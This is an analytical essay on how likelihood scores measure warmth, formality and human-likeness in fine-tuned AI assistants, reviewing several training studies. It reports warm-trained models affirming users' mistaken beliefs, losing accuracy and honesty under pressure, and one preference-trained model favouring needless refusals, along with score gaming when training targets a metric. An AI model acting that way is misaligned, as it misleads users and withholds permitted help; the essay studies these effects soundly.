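To find out how much of a warmth score reflects informality, a researcher needs a separate measure of formality. Human ratings on a graded scale are the obvious choice. *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (2011) reports very poor agreement in earlier work where people labelled sentences as formal or informal without instructions, and it uses a five-point scale instead.

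The simplest automatic measure is the F-score of Heylighen and Dewaele, which needs only the percentage of words in each part of speech:

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

The F-score, a measure of formality, is close to Biber's literate style minus oral style. The LIWC results suggest that texts with high warmth scores tend to have low F-scores, since they contain more pronouns and fewer articles. Anyone with the original datasets could check this quickly. But the F-score doesn't account for slang, and *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (2015) found that it correlated only moderately with human formality ratings. The ratings also rose with sentence length, so people may judge formality partly by a sentence's length and complexity.

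Trained measures do somewhat better. *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018) reports correlations of 0.55 and 0.57 between an automatic formality measure and human ratings in two domains. *A Universal Vibe?* used GPT-4o-mini to rate formality from 0 to 1. The model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77 in English and 0.80 in German, but only 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. These figures are rough because there were only 30 texts per language, and the true English correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.88. Still, a model judge looks usable for English if people also rate a sample.

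No study seems to have validated a likelihood score for formality. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) comes closest. It fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on formal sentences and another on informal ones, and the log ratio of the two copies' probabilities would be a natural formality score. But it used each copy separately to judge the fluency of rewritten sentences, and compared the results with human fluency ratings. A formality score in the style of SocioT could instead keep the speaker fixed and vary the setting, for example "She wrote in the report" and "She texted". That score would need its own validation, because people write reports and text messages about different things.

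Until somebody does this work, a developer who wants to measure formality is better off with a model judge or a trained classifier. Either choice also avoids the problem of shared method.

### Crossing warmth with formality

A direct test would rewrite the same answers in four ways, combining warm or cold with formal or informal. Here is an invented example, for a user who has missed a tax deadline:

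| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | I am very sorry that this has caused you such worry. Please file as soon as you are able, because the penalty increases each month. | I'm so sorry, that sounds really stressful. Just file as soon as you can, 'cause the penalty goes up every month. |
| Cold | You failed to meet the deadline. File immediately, because the penalty increases each month. | Well, you blew it. Just file now, 'cause the penalty goes up every month. |

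Real test answers should be longer than the 300-character cut and differ in manner before it, and the rewriter shouldn't add new subjects such as the user's family. People who don't know the study's purpose should rate the answers for both warmth and formality, and each person should see only one version of an answer. These ratings would show whether the warm rewrites accidentally became less formal.

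The researcher then scores all four versions and calculates two main effects. The effect of warmth is the average score of the two warm versions minus the average of the two cold ones. The effect of informality is the average of the two informal versions minus the average of the two formal ones. The following invented results show three ways the test could turn out:

| | Mostly warmth | Mostly informality | Warmth counts only if informal |
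|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, informal | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Warm, formal | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Cold, informal | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Cold, formal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Effect of warmth** | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.045 |
| **Effect of informality** | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.045 |

In all three cases, the warm informal version scores 0.09 higher than the cold formal one. Comparing only those two versions would not distinguish the cases, because the difference between their scores is always the sum of the two main effects.

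The last column also shows why main effects aren't enough. Warmth raises the score there by 0.08 in informal answers but by only 0.01 in formal ones. The main effects of warmth and informality are equal, which on its own could suggest that the score responds to each separately. A developer could use this score for a chatty assistant, but it would miss nearly all the warmth of a formal, courteous one.

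The experiment wouldn't have to be large. If the effect of warmth varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.05 (another invented figure), 100 questions would be enough to estimate the average effect to within about 0.01. Writing and rating 400 answers would take far more effort than scoring them.

Published studies have come close to parts of this design. In their preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite assistant responses in a warm style, then remove the warmth to make cold versions with the same information. They checked 50 of each by hand. Their instructions for the warm versions also asked for informality, so the pairs differ in both warmth and informality. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reprints the same instructions as a generic method for producing warmth. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) made warm answers from neutral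 ones by adding "Amazing question!", emotional words and emojis. Emojis are informal as well as friendly, so this comparison has the same problem.

Other datasets vary formality without deliberately varying warmth. The GYAFC dataset pairs informal sentences from Yahoo Answers with formal rewrites, and Pavlick and Tetreault's 1,000 rewritten sentences are similar. Warmth scores for these pairs would give a first estimate of the effect of informality without requiring new text. However, the sentences are much shorter than assistant responses, and a formal rewrite is often longer than the original, so the analysis would need to account for length.

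As an alternative to training a model, Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make responses "less human-like but still natural". Some of the rewrites became stilted or excessively formal, and these scored lower on HumT. Others changed only a few words, such as "A great choice!" to "Good selection!", and their scores stayed much the same. The average fall was not significant. A large increase in formality therefore seems to lower HumT, but the more formal rewrites also became mechanical, and nobody rated their formality or scored them for warmth.

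### When informality counts as warmth

A defender of the warmth score could reply that informality is one of the ways people convey warmth. Dropping formal language signals that the speaker regards the other person as a friend, so a score that ignored it would miss part of what readers respond to. Biber's results give this argument some support, since oral registers focus on personal concerns and relationships as well as using more pronouns. Removing all influence of register from a warmth score might therefore make it worse.

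The reply succeeds if informality affects readers' judgments about as much as it affects the score. The crossed experiment can test this, because the raters read the same four versions. Suppose their average warmth ratings on a seven-point scale, again invented, are:

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 5 | 6 |
| Cold | 2 | 3 |

For these readers, warm wording adds 3 points and informality adds 1, a ratio of three to one. In the "mostly warmth" case above, the ratio for the score is 3.5 to one, so the score would give informality roughly the weight that readers give it. In the "mostly informality" case, the score would give informality 3.5 times the weight of warm wording, and the reply would fail. This comparison also answers the objection that one kind of rewriting might have been more drastic than the other, since a more drastic rewrite should affect the readers too.

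The ratio probably varies with the task. *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of chatbot communication styles, notes from earlier research that friendly or informal styles can make a chatbot seem more socially present, but that people may find them inappropriate when they only want to get a task done. Users might welcome "that sounds really stressful" from an assistant that helps them plan a wedding and find it irritating from one that resets their password. GPT-2's probabilities after "The friend said" don't depend on what the user wanted, so the same casual opening could get a similar score in both settings. A developer would therefore need ratings for the kinds of task the assistant performs.

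Even where the reply succeeds, it supports only the claim that the assistant has become warmer, not the specificity claim. This matters to a hospital or bank that wants its assistant to be warmer but no more casual. It should check that the score rises for warm answers that stay formal, and measure formality separately throughout training.

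## Experiments on fine-tuned assistants

Fine-tuning tests a likelihood score more directly than existing text does, because the researchers know what change in manner they intended. If they train a model on warm responses and its warmth score stays flat, the training or the score is faulty. A rise is some evidence that the score is valid, although something other than warmth may have caused it.

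### Training five models to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. They filtered out obscene material, sorted the rest by type (factual, creative, technical, advice, refusals and other) and drew equally from each type so that a model wouldn't learn to be warm only when writing stories, for example. This left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 responses. GPT-4o then rewrote every response in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same.

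They fine-tuned five models on the result: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself. Training ran for ten epochs, or complete passes through the training data. They saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. For the four open models, they did this after 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 epochs. Every checkpoint generated responses to the same 1,500 ShareGPT prompts, none of which came from the training conversations.

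In all five models, the average warmth score rose sharply over the first two epochs and then levelled off. Ibrahim and colleagues chose the epoch 2 checkpoints for their main tests because too much fine-tuning can make a model worse overall.

The steep rise is good evidence that the score responds to this kind of training. The levelling off is harder to interpret. By epoch 2 the models may have matched the style of their training examples and had nothing more to learn from them. Or they may have kept getting warmer in ways the score doesn't capture, for example by adding sympathy after the 300-character cut. Scoring the rewritten training responses would help distinguish these explanations. If their average is close to the plateau, the models probably just matched their examples.

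GPT-4o's curve is weaker evidence than the other four. OpenAI lets customers adjust the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) only through a multiplier. Ibrahim and colleagues tried several multipliers to make GPT-4o's warmth scores follow those of the open models, and settled on 0.25. This was a sensible way to train all five models to about the same degree, but it is also part of the reason GPT-4o's curve resembles the others.

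### Empathy and informality in the same instructions

In their rewriting instructions, which their preprint includes in full, Ibrahim and colleagues ask for messages that sound "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend". Under "warmth", they list empathy with the user's situation, caring language, reassurance and validation of feelings. Under "closeness", they list "a relaxed, conversational, and down-to-earth informal style", the inclusive "we", occasional asides, and contractions such as "don't" and "I'm".

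Most of the second list describes register, so the curve can't show whether the models learned to express concern about the user's worries or only to stop using formal grammar.

The test is even easier to pass because the instructions mention a friend, and a friend is also one of the warm speakers used in the score. A model that learned the imitation well would score higher whether or not readers thought it meant well.

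The instructions rule out some superficial ways of sounding friendly. They forbid emojis and greetings, unless the user has offered a greeting, and discourage fillers like "Oh" and "you know". The models picked up some of these habits anyway. In examples from Ibrahim and colleagues, the warm Qwen model answers a question about the birthplace of Yves Saint Laurent with "Oh, I get it now", and later offers a "fun fact". The warm Mistral model, asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in 2000, apologises for an earlier mix-up that the printed question doesn't mention.

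On their project page, Ibrahim and colleagues give another example, a warm model's possible answer when asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. It begins by calling coughing "an interesting response", which is chattier than a flat denial but doesn't seem more caring.

Because the log ratio is a sum over tokens, a researcher could use the existing responses to work out, with little extra work, how much of the rise comes from each of contractions, pronouns, expressions of sympathy and everything else. The split would be rough, since each token's contribution depends on the words before it. A cleaner test would be to train one model on responses rewritten with only the warmth list, in formal English, and another on responses rewritten with only the closeness list, though this would take more work. If the second model's score rose as much as the first's, the score would be close to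 useless for telling warmth from informality.

In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues describe low scores as a sign of "more formal or distant communication styles", so they seem to have regarded formality then as part of what the score measures. The journal version instead contrasts cooperative relationships with competitive or distant ones. This description fits the theory of warmth better, but the score is the same.

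### Shorter replies and cold training

The warm models wrote shorter replies than the original models (734 characters on average, against 877), and Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for this when they compared error rates. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 0.32 percentage points fewer errors, so the difference in length explains less than half a point of the accuracy gap. The article doesn't report a similar adjustment for the warmth scores.

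These averages also seem to come from the factual questions used to test accuracy, not from the 1,500 prompts used to measure warmth. The two sets of replies could differ a lot in length, since the warmth prompts include requests for stories and code. A developer repeating the study should record the lengths of the responses that GPT-2 scores and how many are shorter than the 300-character cut.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold responses by stripping the warm ones of reassurance, exclamation marks, emotional language and every "we", "us" and "together".

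The cold-trained models' warmth scores could answer the objection that any fine-tuning on ShareGPT raises the score, but the published graph covers only the warm models. Ibrahim and colleagues must have looked at the cold models' scores, because they also used the score to adjust the learning rate of the cold GPT-4o. They mention that cold training was more prone to abrupt drops, which suggests that the scores fell.

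Even a clear fall wouldn't distinguish warmth from informality. The cold instructions don't mention contractions or formality, but a "concise, direct, and information-focused" message is likely to be more formal than a chat with a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. A model trained to be casual but unkind would be a better control.

### The human check

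Besides the score, Ibrahim and colleagues cite human ratings, which they state confirmed that people perceive the fine-tuned models' outputs as warmer than those of the original models. The article leaves the number of raters, the number of responses and the size of the difference to its supplementary information. The ratings are an improvement on the preprint, whose main text mentions none and relies on the earlier validation by Cheng and colleagues.

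The human ratings are the study's best support for the claim that the new versions are warmer on average. The raters judged outputs from the models in question, and their ratings changed in the same direction as the score. This evidence is much more relevant than four students' labels for a mix of web pages and chatbot answers.

It's still a modest test of the score, because a measure as crude as counting contractions would probably have given the same direction for all five models. In a harder test, people would rate the warmth of responses from every checkpoint. If their ratings also rose steeply until epoch 2 and then levelled off, that would be some evidence that the score measures the size of a persona shift as well as its direction. The same people could rate formality, to show whether they noticed a change in register too.

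### What the accuracy findings owe to the score

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's mistaken belief. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better.

These error rates come from GPT-4o's grades of the answers, and people checked a sample of those grades. The warmth score affected the rates only by guiding the choice of epoch 2 and of GPT-4o's learning rate. A different checkpoint might have given somewhat different percentages, but the finding that models trained on these rewritten responses made more mistakes would stand even if the score turned out to be worthless.

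It would be unclear whether to call the cause warmth. The claim that warmth reduces accuracy requires both that the models became warmer and that their warmth made them less accurate. The human ratings support the first point better than the score does, but neither helps much with the second. For example, GPT-4o had instructions to validate users' feelings, and a model could easily extend that habit to validating their beliefs, even if contractions and kind words played no part.

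Ibrahim and colleagues also gave the warmth instructions to three of the original models as a system prompt, which a model receives before the conversation. Accuracy fell again, but the drop was smaller and less consistent. This result involves no checkpoint, so it doesn't depend on the score, even indirectly.

### Scores from a second set of models

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. For the warm versions, they used a close variant of the same warmth instructions. They also trained "adaptive" versions, whose tone depends on the request: warm for emotional problems, direct for factual questions, firm when the user is mistaken, and professional for medical or safety matters. They scored the responses with SocioT warmth and six other evaluators of empathy: two model judges and four small models they had trained themselves.

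The average warmth scores were:

| Model | Original | Adaptive | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.0094 | 0.0117 | 0.0142 |
| Qwen | 0.0100 | 0.0131 | 0.0125 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0104 | 0.0121 | 0.0143 |

The warm version has a higher warmth score than the original in all three families. The other evaluators also rate the warm version higher in 17 of 18 comparisons. On Llama, they rank the versions in the same order as the warmth score, with the original lowest and the warm version highest. For example, GPT-4o's average rating on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.500 for the original, 0.534 for the adaptive version and 0.600 for the warm version.

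Qwen gives the adaptive version the highest warmth score, while five of the six other evaluators score that version below the original. Five of the six also give the warm version the highest score.

One possible reason is chance. The table gives no margins of error, but they can be roughly estimated. Suppose the difference between two versions' warmth scores on the same question has a standard deviation of 0.03 (an invented figure). Over the benchmark's 300 or so questions, the average difference would then have a standard error of about 0.0017. Chance would be very unlikely to produce Llama's rise of 0.0048, but it could easily produce the gap of 0.0006 between the adaptive and warm versions of Qwen. The adaptive version's lead of 0.0031 over the original would be doubtful.

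Shorter answers could also have raised the scores. With the earlier estimate of 0.8 nats for the speaker phrases' own probabilities, an otherwise neutral response scores about 0.011 if it has 70 tokens and about 0.062 if it has 10. If 6% of the Qwen model's answers shrank from 70 tokens to 10, its average would rise by 0.003 with no change in tone. A few more curt replies are plausible, because the adaptive training asked for directness on factual questions and a third of the benchmark consists of questions with one right answer. Human readers and the other evaluators would presumably find such replies less empathetic. Shorter answers would explain Llama's rise only if nearly 10% of the warm model's answers had shrunk that much, which seems unlikely after training on long sympathetic messages.

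On this estimate, nearly all of the original models' average of about 0.01 comes from the speaker phrases rather than the responses. The 51% rise in Llama's score after warmth training, from 0.0094 to 0.0142, therefore doesn't mean that Llama became 51% warmer. Over 70 tokens of text and a 3-token phrase, a rise of 0.0048 per token adds up to about 0.35 nats. If a friendly opening word like "Hey" adds 2.3 nats, as in the earlier invented example, a model could produce the whole rise by starting about 15% of its responses with such a word.

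### How an average can be right when single comparisons are wrong

These results seem odd because Shi and colleagues found that the score often failed to identify the more empathetic response in ready-made pairs. Given that finding, it is unclear how the score can rank models.

Part of the answer is that random errors cancel in an average. If the true average rise were 0.0048, with the same invented standard deviation of 0.03, the warm model's response would score higher than the original's in only about 56% of single comparisons. But the average over 300 questions would show a fall less than 1% of the time.

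That doesn't explain the score's worst failure, its preference for short neutral replies over sympathetic ones, because an error that consistently favours short texts won't cancel out however many responses a developer collects. It can still cancel out when comparing two models whose replies are similar in length. Replies from the two versions of Llama probably differed in length much less than the replies in the ready-made pairs.

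However, fine-tuning can distort a comparison of average scores by changing the length of replies, the number of questions the assistant asks or the subjects it brings up. Before relying on an average, a developer should therefore check that the two versions don't differ much in these respects, or compare only responses that are similar in them.

### Fine-tuning without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues also dispute that warmth causes the loss of accuracy. They reconstructed the ShareGPT training set on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained warm, adaptive and "no-tone" versions of each model on it. They trained the no-tone version on the original, unrewritten ChatGPT responses. If it loses as much accuracy as the warm version, the loss must come at least partly from training on these conversations.

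The table shows the change from the original model on four benchmarks that both teams used in some form, and on CounselBench, where GPT-4o rates the empathy of answers to mental health questions from 1 to 5:

| Benchmark | Llama, no-tone | Llama, warm | Qwen, no-tone | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, no-tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
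| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | −0.16 | −0.08 | +0.32 | +0.34 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| CounselBench (empathy) | −0.22 | +0.81 | −0.91 | +0.05 | −0.36 | +0.94 |

On the first four benchmarks, the warm version did worse than the no-tone version in only 4 of 12 comparisons, and never by more than 0.04. Most of the performance loss in this experiment therefore can't be due to warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations are unlike the test questions. ShareGPT conversations have many turns, while the benchmarks mostly consist of single, self-contained questions.

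This conflicts with the results for the Oxford cold models, which were also trained on ShareGPT conversations but lost little or no accuracy. The amount of training may explain some of the conflict. Shi and colleagues trained on nearly five times as many conversations, even if the Oxford conversations are counted once for each of their two epochs, and used twice the learning rate of the open Oxford models. Both differences give a model more opportunity to lose existing knowledge. Learning to be concise and direct might also improve the cold models' accuracy enough to hide some harm from the fine-tuning, a benefit the no-tone control lacks.

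The question format probably matters too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-form answers. A model that only picks an option has little room to soften a correction or agree with a worried user. The Oxford warm models, except for the smallest, also maintained their performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. On TriviaQA, where both sets of models wrote their answers, warm training reduced performance more than no-tone training did for Llama and Qwen, but the reverse was true for DeepSeek.

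Some of Shi and colleagues' results do suggest that warmth can be harmful. They made another training set of 4,803 examples, chosen to resemble the test questions. Warm training on it did little harm to general knowledge or mathematics, but scores fell on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure. The warm versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek changed by −0.23, −0.09 and −0.13. The adaptive versions, which were warm only for some requests, did better in all three families, changing by −0.08, +0.20 and −0.06. The experiment didn't include a no-tone version, so it's hard to say how much of the fall came from warmth itself, but tone clearly made a difference.

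Comparison with the original model seems to overstate the harm from warmth when the training data match the test poorly. Warmth itself may still do some harm, especially when honesty means contradicting someone.

The no-tone control is just as useful for measuring persona. Qwen's empathy ratings averaged 3.95 for the original model, 3.04 for the no-tone version and 4.00 for the warm version. Ordinary fine-tuning on ShareGPT made the model much less empathetic, and the warm rewriting raised its rating by nearly a point compared with the no-tone version. Comparing the warm version only with the original would miss this effect. The original is the right baseline for judging whether users will find the new assistant warmer than the old one, but measuring the effect of the warm examples requires the no-tone version.

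The same would apply to likelihood scores, but the published warmth scores cover only the original, adaptive and warm versions. Scoring the no-tone version would show how much of the rise in Llama's warmth score, from 0.0094 to 0.0142, came from the warm tone.

### DumT: training towards a lower score

So far, the score has mostly been used to measure the effects of training that had another target. Cheng and colleagues used HumT to choose the training data. Their method, DumT, uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response more probable and the worse one less probable. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the response with the lower HumT, and trained a comparison model on 500 pairs chosen without regard to HumT.

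On 3,565 new prompts, DumT had a significantly lower average HumT than both the original and the comparison model. The comparison model's HumT fell too, presumably because people tended to prefer the lower-scoring responses anyway.

Cheng and colleagues checked that the model hadn't become worse with RewardBench, which tests how often a model favours the better of two responses. The overall score rose from 0.65 to 0.70. The parts are much less even:

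| RewardBench test | Original | Comparison | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat (alpacaeval-easy) | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Hard chat (alpacaeval-hard) | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Mathematical reasoning (math-prm) | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Refusing when it should (xstest-should-refuse) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Responding when it should (xstest-should-respond) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

DumT scored 0.12 on easy chat, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it systematically favoured the response that the benchmark counts as worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute the decline in chat to human-like openings such as "Sure, I can help with that!", which are more common in the responses that the benchmark counts as better. But the comparison model, which had the same kind of preference training without any selection on HumT, fell to 0.22, so that training accounts for 0.69 of the total fall of 0.79.

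The same caution applies to the gains. Cheng and colleagues point out that in the mathematics test, the pronoun "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model can do well by avoiding "I" without getting better at mathematics. The comparison model also reached an overall score of about 0.67, so only about 0.03 of the improvement can be attributed to HumT.

The last row looks like a real side effect of HumT. The comparison model favoured an answer over a needless refusal as often as the original did, while DumT's score dropped to 0.49. Refusals are often impersonal. One published training pair, for example, favours "I am an AI and do not have a physical form" over a chatty reply that claims to be 30 years old. A model that learns to prefer such refusals may also prefer them when a plain answer would be better. HumT was supposed to measure tone, but selecting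 on it apparently also affected whether the model favoured answering or refusing.

Human readers were split almost evenly, favouring DumT by 40% to 36%, which is some reassurance that the new responses weren't bad. The split is weak evidence about whether HumT measures human-likeness, because participants chose the response they preferred, not the one that sounded more human. The prompts also came only from the roughly 30% of the test set where DumT's score was clearly lower.

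### MaxHumT: training towards a higher score

Cheng and colleagues also tried the reverse, a model trained to be as human-like as possible. They varied the number of training pairs and the minimum difference in HumT within each pair. The average HumT of the resulting models was:

| Minimum difference | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
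| 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.042 |

With a minimum difference of 0 or 0.1, the models had about the same HumT score as the original. Higher minimums raised the score, but not in any regular way. Doubling the data lowered it at 0.2 and raised it at 0.25. None of these models scored above 0.51 on RewardBench overall, compared with 0.65 for the original.

The training may have failed, and the RewardBench results suggest that it damaged the models, so this result doesn't show that HumT is a bad measure. Still, if a lower score is easy to produce and a higher one is not, a developer can't freely adjust HumT in both directions. It would also be interesting to know whether people thought the model that reached 0.048 sounded more human than the original. If they didn't, the score rose without an increase in the trait.

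### Why optimising a score weakens it as evidence

A high score is evidence of a trait because the two tend to occur together in ordinary text. Training on the score can break this correlation, because it rewards anything that raises the score, including text that scores high without showing the trait.

Even with mild selection, a developer who looks only at the score will overestimate how much a trait has increased. Suppose that a warmth score correlates at 0.5 with the warmth that readers perceive, and that both follow bell curves. A developer has an assistant write ten responses to every prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The average score rises by about 1.5 standard deviations, but perceived warmth rises by only half as much. The rest of the increase is error that happened to raise the scores of the chosen responses.

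Fine-tuning can do worse than this because it isn't limited to responses the assistant would have written anyway. A model trained hard enough on the warmth score could learn to reply "Just OK." instead of offering to listen, which would raise its score without making it warmer. The correlation of 0.5 came from ordinary text and no longer applies.

A change in the score is therefore weaker evidence the more the training relied on the score. Shi and colleagues didn't use the warmth score in training, so the higher scores of their warm models are fairly clean evidence, apart from the problems of length and register. Ibrahim and colleagues used it only to pick a checkpoint and set a learning rate, which left little room for training to exploit the score's errors. In DumT, HumT determined which examples the model was trained on. The model's lower HumT shows that the optimisation worked, but it's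 weak evidence that the responses sound less human. The participants' comments about friendliness are more convincing than the score.

One remedy is to train on one measure and test with another. Shi and colleagues did this in a small experiment with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its responses. The reward used empathy ratings from the language model GLM-4-9B, while GPT-4o rated the trained model on CounselBench. The model's average CounselBench rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92, which is better evidence than a rise in GLM-4-9B's own ratings. But two language models may overrate the same phrases, so a developer who trains on any automatic score should also have people rate the responses without seeing that score.

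## Choosing, keeping and replacing the reference model

Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both computed all their trait scores with GPT-2. A developer who measures an assistant now and again next year has to decide whether to keep relying on a model from 2019. People tend to call anything that goes wrong with such a series "drift", but the word covers four problems with different causes:

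| Problem | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar text | The assistant's prose moves away from anything the reference model learned | GPT-2 scores a reply full of bold headings |
| Replacement | The reference model, between two measurements | GPT-2 scores the old version, and a newer model scores the new one |
| Self-scoring | The reference model, together with the assistant | Each version of an assistant scores its own replies |
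| Shifting meaning | What people take the speaker phrases to imply | "My idol said" suggests a pop star to one reader and a false god to another |

Freezing the reference model prevents replacement and self-scoring, but it doesn't solve the problems of unfamiliar text and shifting meaning, which probably get worse the longer the model stays frozen.

### Old model, new prose

GPT-2 was trained on web pages collected before 2018, so its training data contained almost no chatbot replies. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, Llama 3's answer about the best US presidents reaches a numbered list in bold, marked with double asterisks, well before the 300-character cutoff. GPT-2's training data provides little basis for estimating which speaker would be more likely to produce that formatting.

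Detecting machine-written text poses a similar problem, because many detectors rely on a text's probability under a reference model. *DivScore* (2025) points out that detectors built on general-purpose models assume those models know the text's subject area well. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) notes that how well such detectors work depends on the reference model and on the text's length and structure.

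This applies only in part to trait scores. A detector uses the probability itself, but a trait score compares the probabilities after two speaker phrases, so a double asterisk that is equally improbable after both cancels out. It still takes up some of the 300 characters, and any slight difference between the two probabilities is probably close to arbitrary. Fine-tuning that replaces bulleted lists with plain paragraphs could therefore move the warmth score for reasons unrelated to warmth. A developer can check for this by stripping the formatting from both versions' replies and scoring them again.

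### What a new reference model adds

Write T_R(s) for the score of text s under reference model R. Let T̄_R(old) and T̄_R(new) be the average scores of the two versions' replies to the same prompts. The persona shift under R is

Δ_R = T̄_R(new) − T̄_R(old)

Now bring in a second reference model, Q, and let g(s) = T_Q(s) − T_R(s) be the gap between the two scores of one text. If the developer scored the old version with R and scores the new version with Q, the apparent shift is

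T̄_Q(new) − T̄_R(old) = Δ_R + ḡ(new)

where ḡ(new) is the average gap over the new version's replies. The result mixes a change in the assistant with a change of instrument, and the two averages alone can't separate them.

Scoring both versions with Q is better, but it need not reproduce the original shift:

Δ_Q = Δ_R + [ḡ(new) − ḡ(old)]

The term in brackets is zero only if the average gap is the same for both sets of replies. A constant gap would cancel. If the replies were equally long, the part of the gap due to the speaker phrases' own probabilities would cancel too. But fine-tuning changes which words the assistant uses, and the two reference models may score those words differently.

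Suppose a hospital trains its chatty assistant to be more sympathetic and more formal. The old replies average four casual expressions and one sympathetic one, and the new replies average one casual expression and three sympathetic ones. Under R, each expression of either kind adds 0.02 to the score. Under Q, a casual expression adds 0.01 and a sympathetic one adds 0.03.

| | Score under R | Score under Q | Gap (Q − R) |
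|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| New version | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| **Shift** | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 |

The assistant's warmth score fell with R as the reference model and rose with Q. A developer who scored the old version with R and the new one with Q would get 0.10 both times and conclude that nothing had changed. We can't tell from the algebra which reference model is right, because that depends on how warm people find the replies.

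### When Google retrained a scorer

Something like this has happened with Perspective API, a free Google service that rates how toxic a text is. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored about 99,000 prompts from a dataset published in 2020. The service had originally classed 21,744 of them as toxic, but in February 2023 it classed only 11,676 as toxic.

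They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark whose stored scores came from different dates. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. In the stored scores, 10.7% of outputs from OpenAI's text-curie-001 were classed as toxic, compared with 9.3% for a model from Anthropic. After rescoring, the figures were 9.0% and 9.5%, which reversed the order of the two models.

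Pozzobon and colleagues call it incorrect to combine old scores for prompts with new scores for the models' continuations, although this was standard practice. They recommend rescoring every text in a comparison.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Google's Perspective API. Google retrained the service without version numbers and is closing it at the end of 2026, after which nobody can repeat the measurements in those papers. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts, which record how it behaved but can't be used to score new texts.

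Perspective is a classifier trained on people's labels, so we can't infer much about likelihood scores from the size of these changes. A copy of GPT-2 on a developer's own disk won't change unless the developer changes it. But if the developer scores text through a company's hosted model, the company may update or withdraw the model, and it may not provide token probabilities.

### Letting the assistant score itself

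If each version of the assistant scores its own replies, the reference model changes with every round of training, and the apparent shift again includes the unknown term ḡ(new). The assistant is newer than GPT-2 and better fitted to its own style, but neither advantage removes this term.

The error could even hide successful training. Suppose that before training, the assistant gives "I'm so sorry" a probability of 0.01 after "The friend said" and 0.001 after "The dictator said". The phrase adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the log ratio. Warmth training then makes the phrase more likely in almost any context, raising the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.1. The phrase now adds only log 2 ≈ 0.7. The assistant says kind things more often, but each one adds less to the log ratio, because training raised its probability by a larger factor after "The dictator said" than after "The friend said".

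*Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) avoided this kind of problem in an experiment with a similar design, which compared the probabilities of the same poem after different prompts. It used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training as an assistant. The stated reason was to avoid a "helpful assistant" effect and make sure the role came from the prompt.

A developer could also freeze the assistant's base model and use it to score every later version. The scoring model would then stay the same across versions, but assistants built on different base models would be scored on different scales. Ibrahim and colleagues could plot five assistants on one graph because they scored them all with GPT-2.

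A reference model may also give better scores to text like its own. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-2 Large to measure the perplexity of text written by four sizes of GPT-2. Perplexity is lower when the reference model assigns a text higher probability, and people often read a low value as a sign of quality. The results were 12.5 for Small, 11.4 for Medium, 7.5 for Large and 8.5 for XL, so Large scored better than the more powerful XL when Large was also the reference model.

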